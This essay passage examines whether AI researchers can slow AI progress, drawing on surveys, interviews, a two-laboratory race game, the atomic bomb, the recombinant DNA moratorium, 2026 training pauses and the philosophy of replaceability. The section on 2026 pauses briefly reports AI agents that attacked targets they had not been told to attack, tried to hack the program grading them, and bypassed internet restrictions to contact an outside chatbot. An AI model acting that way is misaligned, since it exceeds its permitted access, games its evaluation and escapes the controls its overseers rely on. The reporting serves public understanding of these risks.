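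Nearly a quarter of researchers' answers to an open question about their chief concern mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it. Karanam, who sorted most of these answers herself, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind or who would commit it. A researcher with only a vague fear of misuse is under little pressure to change her work, because she cannot tell from it what she would need to do differently.

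### How many fear the worst

The open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received answers from 3,718 people. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing some in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Around 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, the fear that advanced AI will cause an irreversible catastrophe. According to Karanam, this share was similar in academia and industry.

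Worry about the speed of development came to 1.6%, about 60 people. Another 1.0% worried that progress might stall.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few prominent voices. It fairly corrects the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. However, the question recorded only each person's greatest worry, so the 3% leaves out anyone who sees a real chance of catastrophe in twenty years but is more bothered by fake videos today. The survey also counted related fears in other categories. Problems of alignment and control made up a further 4.0%, and unspecified fears about safety 1.6%.

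The research organisation AI Impacts asked about the same danger differently and got a much more alarming result. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of respondents put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

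The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. Each question also suits the interests of the team that asked it. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and even people who have barely thought about the subject give a number in answer to its question. The UCL team openly criticizes that focus, and its question doesn't capture a respondent's second-biggest worry.

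Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her case for asking is strong, but people can easily mistake a probability for a feeling. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas to most people it sounds like a plane they would refuse to board. A researcher who gives that figure may be frightened, or may only mean that she cannot rule out doom.

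The AI Impacts survey contains one sign that the pace of progress had surprised people. In the preprint, which Korzekwa (2024) co-wrote, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in a similar previous survey.

Mixed feelings may be more common than either alarm or calm. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise Luye Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which grouped people by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive. Coxon, who still expects AI to speed up medicine, would probably belong to the largest group, as would many people who have never considered resigning.

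### Interviews closer to the laboratories

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

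That is 80% of the sample, but the figure shouldn't be applied to researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, through workshops on related topics, and through personal contacts and recommendations. They widened the range of opinion by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but nearly everyone they spoke to had some reason to be interested in the subject.

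The counts are also less precise than they appear. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for its charts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. In the body of the paper, the figure is half of the 20 people who clearly addressed a very similar question.

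The interviews describe the divide between laboratories and universities well. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the matter little thought. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever consider it, and another said that anyone who brings it up in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

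Participants offered three explanations for this divide. A former laboratory researcher attributed it to experience, because people inside had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory. Sceptics added that laboratories depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Outsiders should give the insiders' alarm a good deal of weight if experience explains most of the divide, but much less if recruitment or money does. Twenty-five interviews cannot settle which explains most of it, and all three are probably true to some extent.

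O'Donovan and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people slightly further away, and they read their own results as support. But their respondents were mostly academics, who are not the people closest to frontier models. In the interviews, the staff who worked with those models were more confident, at least about where the research was heading. They did not all agree, though, and one said that self-improvement was already happening and looked "much more gradual" than the usual story of a sudden take-off.

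Participants described some fears that come close to a sense of being carried along. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. In six, they feared that people would lose their jobs or their relevance, and one professor expected AI companies to need far fewer researchers. But these fears are mostly about the future of society, and a researcher who believes that regulators will never catch up can still feel fully in control of her own work.

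### The pause letter of 2023

Complaints that AI moves too fast predate the models of 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories that spring to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through written forms. *Why They're Worried* is a course paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was not peer reviewed.

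Every signatory who replied thought the pace of AI development was wrong. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Many signatories wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter could also give companies some justification for being cautious.

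Several of them explained the speed in the same way that Marks and Coxon later did. Phillip Isola, a professor who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, said that "this is all happening because of competition". Benjamin Kuipers, another professor, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The idea that competition traps the laboratories was already circulating in 2023, among people who were mostly describing somebody else's situation. It may be correct, but a laboratory employee who says it in 2026 is partly repeating a familiar explanation and may not be drawing on anything she saw at work.

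All of these people had signed the letter, so their agreement about the pace is almost no evidence about the views of researchers who refused to sign or never heard of it.

### Why surveys and testimony differ

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* contrasts a Pew study, in which 56% of AI experts predicted that AI would have positive effects on society, with a 2023 survey of 232 scientists from the wider scientific community. Those scientists were more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life, by nearly three to one. People who chose AI as a career tend to think well of it, so surveys of AI researchers sample a fairly hopeful group. By contrast, reporters looking for testimony start with people who have resigned or complained.

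The wording of a question has a similar effect, because far fewer people will name a danger unprompted than will call it serious once someone has described it to them. Field and colleagues spent most of an hour on the automation of AI research before they drew conclusions about how worried their participants were. The UCL respondents were given an empty text box, where they could mention recursive self-improvement, fake news, unemployment or anything else that came to mind.

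Timing may matter more than either, because the UCL survey was answered two years, and Field's interviews took place one year, before Coxon resigned. If Andrew Curran is right that the mood at the laboratories changed in June 2026, all of these studies were done too early to record it.

They also include too few laboratory staff to test Marks's claim that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and seven current employees are far too few to tell which. Even if Field and colleagues had picked those seven at random and none had been troubled, the true share of troubled staff could still be about a third.

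The studies also do not measure the feeling itself. Their published results cover AI's risks, its benefits, when it is likely to arrive and who should be responsible for it, but not whether researchers feel able to influence the speed of their own projects or would slow down if rival companies did. The closest substitute is agreement that AGI is inevitable, but this is associated more with enthusiasm than with distress. Worry about speed is no better a measure, since people who have never trained a model can feel it just as strongly.

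A useful survey of laboratory staff would ask separately about being absorbed in the work, believing that progress is inevitable, and feeling that competition leaves no choice. Employees would have to trust that their answers were anonymous. The results for pretraining researchers should be reported separately from those for safety researchers, who supply most of the public testimony. The survey would also need to be repeated with the same people, including those who leave. Coxon would have given very different answers in 2023, when he was marvelling at a crossword, than in the week before he resigned.

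## Is the pace really beyond researchers' control?

About half of the respondents in the University College London survey called artificial general intelligence inevitable. That can mean that the technology will come eventually, that progress toward it will continue at about its present speed, or that no group of researchers can change either of those things. Only the third claim would mean that the pace is beyond researchers' control, and it does not follow from the first two.

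Advanced AI seems likely to come eventually, because the basic methods are public and many companies and governments want the results. Whether it comes in 2028 or 2060 still matters to people who want to slow it down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has no doubt that the technology is coming, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

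The pace of AI progress depends on how much companies spend, how many chips they buy and how many people work on it. OpenAI has published a score for how well its models predict text after pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then improved steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. A company could have made those investments later or made smaller ones.

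If two hundred researchers at a lab resigned, they might delay a model by months, even though one resignation may change nothing. Forecasts can make this collective influence hard to see. In an ancient puzzle called the idle argument, a sick man need not call a doctor, because he is fated either to recover or not. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Similarly, a forecast that some system will exist by 2028 may assume that researchers will keep building it, and may be correct only if they do.

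### Determinism and momentum

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a careful defence of this view in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?". He noted that separate inventors often reach the same device at about the same time, and that few devices appear long before their time. This is decent evidence that inventions come in a rough order, but weak evidence about how quickly one follows another. Heilbroner also thought that technology dominates mainly in periods when market forces have unleashed technical change and the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary. On his account, people could regain some control by building better institutions.

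The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a middle position, which he called technological momentum. People can steer a young technology fairly easily, but it becomes harder to steer as it grows and more factories, trained staff, investors and customers depend on it.

One of his examples comes from the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure, and the war led the company to build huge plants. Afterwards it used its underused equipment and specialists to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the petrol could not compete, and the company, by then part of IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the new Nazi government. Managers could have stopped at any stage, but the longer they continued, the more they would have had to write off.

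Frontier laboratories have similar commitments, including data centres they must pay for and thousands of employees trained in one family of methods. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice" exists when people first introduce a technique. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix their choices in place. If Hughes and Winner are right, AI researchers have less control now than they had in 2016, and they will have even less in 2030. Hughes also thought that outside shocks, such as the 1973 oil crisis, could break momentum.

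### A race between two laboratories

Laboratory staff most often cite competition as the reason for the speed. A simple game shows what competition does and does not explain. Suppose laboratories A and B each choose to slow down or race. In each pair of invented numbers below, the first is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| What they do | Commercial gain only | Danger included |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
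| A slows, B races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| A races, B slows | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

When only commercial gain counts, laboratory A does better by racing whatever laboratory B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow is unreliable because each laboratory gains by breaking it. They need penalties for breaking the promise, or enough future dealings with each other that breaking it brings no net gain.

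Now suppose racing is dangerous and a disaster at either laboratory would hurt both. The right-hand column subtracts 2 from every outcome in which at least one races. If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If B races, A should still race, since −1 is better than −2. Each would slow if it were sure the other would. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Let *p* be the probability that B slows. Slowing is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, to A, and racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. Slowing is therefore better for A whenever *p* is above one half. A laboratory in this position needs good evidence about what its rival is doing, rather than a treaty with penalties.

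The best choice also depends heavily on how much a second racer adds to the danger. If two racing laboratories caused a loss of 4 instead of 2, a laboratory whose rival was racing would get −3 by racing too and −2 by slowing, so A should slow even if B does not. Someone who thinks the first racer already creates nearly all the danger will see no point in slowing alone.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that presents a richer version of this game, in which the players may differ in capability and may be unsure whether there is any prize to win. In the outcome the preprint calls Trust, both prefer to pause but each fears the other will take advantage. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

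Public statements cannot show whether the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Executives in either would want everyone to slow down, and those in a prisoner's dilemma would readily call for it while planning to race. Actions that hurt a laboratory's competitive position are better evidence. OpenAI paused some training in September 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said this hurt the company competitively. They also said such decisions are hard when a company does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, which is the difficulty in an assurance game. Anthropic has postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

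The companies may have had other motives, such as fear of lawsuits or of losing worried staff. Still, the assurance game fits the two leading laboratories better than the prisoner's dilemma does, at least for delays of only a few weeks. It fits the US government less well. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Someone who believes this puts a very high value on racing alone. If that value rises from 4 to 6 in the table, the lone racer gets 4 after subtracting the danger. That is more than the 3 for slowing together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

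### The atomic bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, for reasons of conscience. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he returned to Britain. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others planned to wait until after the first test to discuss the bomb's use, and a few worried about their careers.

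Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Robert Wilson said decades later that he could not understand why he had not left then. He said it was as though they had all been programmed to do one thing, and that the idea of leaving was not in the air.

Oppenheimer said at his 1954 security clearance hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was explaining why his resistance to the hydrogen bomb had faded once a better design appeared in 1951, and he added that the same had been true of the atomic bomb. Both he and Wilson were describing absorption in the work more than competition, and by then the rival that had justified the race was no longer in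 it.

Other scientists objected without leaving. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and warned of an arms race. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman against using the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms and refused to surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the petition from reaching Truman in time.

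Somebody would probably have built an atomic bomb eventually, since physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939. The United States had one by 1945 because it spent about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people. The case is poor evidence that scientists could not have changed the timing, because hardly any of them tried. By the time Franck and Szilard objected to the bomb's use, the army could finish it without them.

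AI researchers are freer to explain why they quit than scientists on the atomic bomb were. The bomb was a secret wartime project with one customer, and the authorities made Rotblat leave without telling colleagues his reasons, whereas Jacob Coxon could post his for anyone to read. But a mass resignation at one frontier laboratory would leave several others at work, while one at Los Alamos in 1944 would have stalled the only project that was close to a bomb.

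### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists were far more successful thirty years later. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, and some worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter in which they asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria.

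As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments. The rules relied partly on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

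Berg and his ten colleagues had no power to order anyone to stop, but they changed the timing and conditions of work in their field. Genetic engineering still came, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982. Even if they had believed all along that the technology was inevitable, they would still have been right to ask for a delay.

A moratorium was much easier for the biologists than it would be for AI researchers. They could list the dangerous experiments and leave the rest of biology alone. Public money paid for most of the work, so a funding agency could enforce the rules, and almost nobody had yet invested in companies that depended on the research. They could also develop a safeguard within months, while nobody knows how long alignment will take. Even so, the moratorium bound only scientists who worked in the open. The Soviet Union had recently set up Biopreparat, a secret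 organisation that went on to use genetic engineering to develop weapons.

### What the laboratories paused in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face changed executives' minds more than anything else. Amodei stresses that OpenAI's agents attacked targets they had not been told to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems, and on 31 August the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

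OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on the 20th an agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By 22 November it had pretraining scores to publish for GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, which suggests the pause did not delay its research for long.

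These episodes show that a company can stop particular kinds of work within days when it is alarmed enough. At Anthropic, at least, the episodes had little effect on the overall pace, which METR in October still estimated at about twice its earlier rate.

OpenAI's messages were mixed even before the September pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on 6 September the company published both Pachocki's warning against maximum speed and a post about how much work its agents were doing. OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

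Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause similar work until suitable safeguards were in place. No such agreement existed in the summer of 2026. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but none had a duty to do so.

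### Amodei's plan for pacing

In January 2026 Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read him as saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. Eight months later Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He attributed the change to the Hugging Face incident and the beginnings of recursive self-improvement. His later essay also links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from laboratory staff.

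He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that researchers could now use the extra time well, because today's models are good enough subjects for that research.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI soon followed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis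 Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the general pace of AI progress. He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was transferring more than 100 further employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

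Anthropic postponed its most important project as a precaution, even though it expected to lose ground. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that decisions affect the pace, though the step was small. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November.

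When Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model to help build stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer he thinks companies could wait if their rivals had to do the same.

Executives made all these decisions. A pretraining researcher at Anthropic who had wanted a delay in October could not have ordered one. But the company could not have hired a hundred people, or moved them to safety work, without their cooperation, so employees acting together have some influence over decisions that none of them can make alone.

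### OpenAI's proposal of common limits

OpenAI's main proposal came in Pachocki's second essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that developers should track how well their models predict text and use this score to set shared limits. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The score, called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. With the usual natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

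OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He proposes this because he thinks AI could produce a surge of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that monitoring probably would not keep up. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematical problems once it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.7 and 0.68, though he cannot say what they will be.

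A limit of this kind would be very useful to companies in an assurance game, because each could see how close the others were to it. But perplexity scores are hard to compare, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The scores also don't measure much of what makes a model capable. Reasoning models arrived between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's score barely changed, so a limit based on perplexity alone would not have accounted for them. Pachocki admits that reasoning raises capabilities without lowering perplexity, and he wants to combine the score with other measurements.

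PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he did not set a first limit or a date. Altman supported him, and on 30 November Altman and Brockman published their own statement. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. At the start of December, the companies had several compatible proposals but had not agreed on a number.

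### The case that slowing will fail

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that US models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which seems tolerable. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is at least as long as the whole lead, so either China must slow down as well or the lead must grow.

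Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and measures against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. In the Leuven preprint, a stronger fear of catastrophe stops a laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. This is a fair warning, but the preprint's model is simple and has only two players. A shortage of chips limits what a laggard can do, even if the laggard still wants to sprint.

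Others question how much a Chinese lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China and how much on the benefits he expects from AI.

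The US government is a more immediate obstacle. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay and rejected a slowdown. His opposition affects voluntary agreements as well as new laws, because competitors who agree to limit progress may break antitrust law, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support. Alberto concluded that the plan would not happen. The Chinese newspaper Global Times was also hostile, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

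The refusal is only partial. In his sequel, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. Both could give rivals better information about each other, which players in an assurance game lack, though neither limits the pace. A company can also delay its own training run without anyone's permission.

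Verifying an agreement may prove harder than the politics of reaching one. The New Indian Express compares AI with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference. But thezvi reports that laboratories have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and nobody has proposed a realistic way to place them in Chinese laboratories.

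Together, these objections make a strong case against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against delays of weeks or a few months, or against an agreement among American companies that are already far ahead. Researchers who say that nothing can be done are usually thinking of the long slowdown, which is the hardest of these to achieve.

### Inevitability in the US Senate

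Political refusal can depend on what lawmakers believe is possible. Leach studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She looked for recurring stories about what AI has done and will do, and examined how speakers used them to argue about regulation. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In her analysis, their accounts of progress supported some kinds of regulation and made others seem infeasible or even anti-American. She argues that the pursuit of ever larger general-purpose models was never inevitable, and that a few powerful people at a small number of companies chose it.

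She takes a comparison from Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared as it spread. When farm workers' representatives sued over the use of public money, many people dismissed them as opponents of progress, and their complaint about who gained and who lost got little attention.

Leach's study is a close reading by one researcher who is openly critical of the industry. It can show which arguments the witnesses used, but not whether a senator would have voted differently without them. The influence she describes is still plausible, because lawmakers who think a technology will arrive at a set time whatever they do have little reason to debate its pace.

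The same belief affects AI companies. In the assurance game above, each company should race if it thinks the other is more likely than not to race. If both hear often enough that nobody will slow down, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

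## Is a researcher excused if someone else would have done the work?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make systems such as ChatGPT possible, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself for his part in creating such systems with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He also said that part of him regretted his life's work, according to The San Juan Daily Star.

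The excuse is common. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Elon Musk on why he stopped holding back on AI. In June 2025 he said he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Musk was talking about the whole technology, whereas Hinton was talking about one person's share of the work, so Hinton's excuse could be true even if AI were easy to stop. For example, a government might be able to close a laboratory tomorrow even if the laboratory could replace any one of its engineers within a month.

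### The argument, and a chemist who needs a job

The replaceability argument is for a researcher who suspects that it would be better if nobody did her work. A colleague who thinks the work does good has nothing to excuse. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. If she turns the work down, someone else will do it.
2. That person will do it as soon and as well, so the harm will be the same.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
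4. Therefore she does nothing wrong by doing the work.

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known test of this reasoning for *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In the book, J. J. C. Smart defends and Williams attacks the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

Williams imagined a chemist, George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare and says he can't accept. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its work regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

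Utilitarians should tell George to take the job, and Williams thought they would have to find the answer obvious. He objected that this leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does, rather than for what other people do (*Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a University of Notre Dame adaptation of his text for students). Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) describe the doctrine he was attacking as negative responsibility, which makes people answerable for too much, including the acts of others.

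Williams connected this idea with integrity, by which he meant a kind of wholeness in which a person's actions come from the commitments that make him who he is. If George refuses, his rival may make worse weapons, but they will come from the rival's projects. If George accepts, he makes the weapons himself and must set aside one of his deepest convictions because of what somebody else would otherwise do.

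This argument helps only people who have such convictions. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse, but notes that many people have no deep commitment against the controversial jobs open to them, and that the young may not have formed any yet. He adds that integrity can also favour taking a job one hates, as when Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. So integrity may give a pretraining researcher who dreads superintelligence a reason to leave, but it gives no such reason to a colleague who is untroubled by it.

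### Glover on making no difference

Two years after Williams, Glover took up the excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His example was a scientist who wants to work on chemical and biological weapons but admits it would be better if his country did no such research. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover held that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but that acts that seem to make no difference often do make one. He dealt separately with the excuse that one's share of a harm is too small to matter, arguing that a hundredth of a harm counts as a hundredth, not as zero.

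Glover thought it was no answer to the scientist to ask, as many people would, what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that a fair description of the scientist's act has to include its circumstances. Everyone doing the same would then mean every qualified biologist taking such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, which would change nothing. One could forbid the scientist to consider what others will do, but the same rule would lead to bad decisions elsewhere. For example, a country that ignored its enemies' likely reactions might disarm alone and be destroyed.

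Glover put more trust in side effects. The other applicants for the weapons job probably don't choose their work by how useful it is to society, so little useful research is lost if one of them takes it. A scientist who does care about usefulness might have found a better project, which won't get done if he takes the job. His acceptance may also make weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he may shift the moral climate of science slightly, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

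He might instead plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover warned that constant deceit in one part of life is hard to keep from spreading to the rest, and that someone who often feels disgusted with himself may lose the self-respect he needs to act morally at all.

The scientist may still be right to take the job. Glover conceded that the reasons for taking it might outweigh the reasons against it for someone obscure, with a large family and little chance of other work, and George fits that description fairly well.

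Williams had already considered such side effects and dismissed them in George's case. He thought George was too little known to set a precedent and that other chemists had probably made up their minds. For AI researchers, who is right depends on how public the refusal is. An engineer who ignores a recruiter's email is in George's position, but Jacob Coxon was not, because he resigned in public.

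Glover also described spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. When a small party gains votes, it looks more likely to win and so gains more. Resignations could spread the same way, though Glover admitted that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow. Resignations would also use up the available replacements. If fifty suitable people are waiting for jobs and two hundred researchers leave, at least a hundred and fifty posts stay empty, even though each researcher could truthfully have said that the laboratory would find someone else.

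### How to estimate a researcher's net effect

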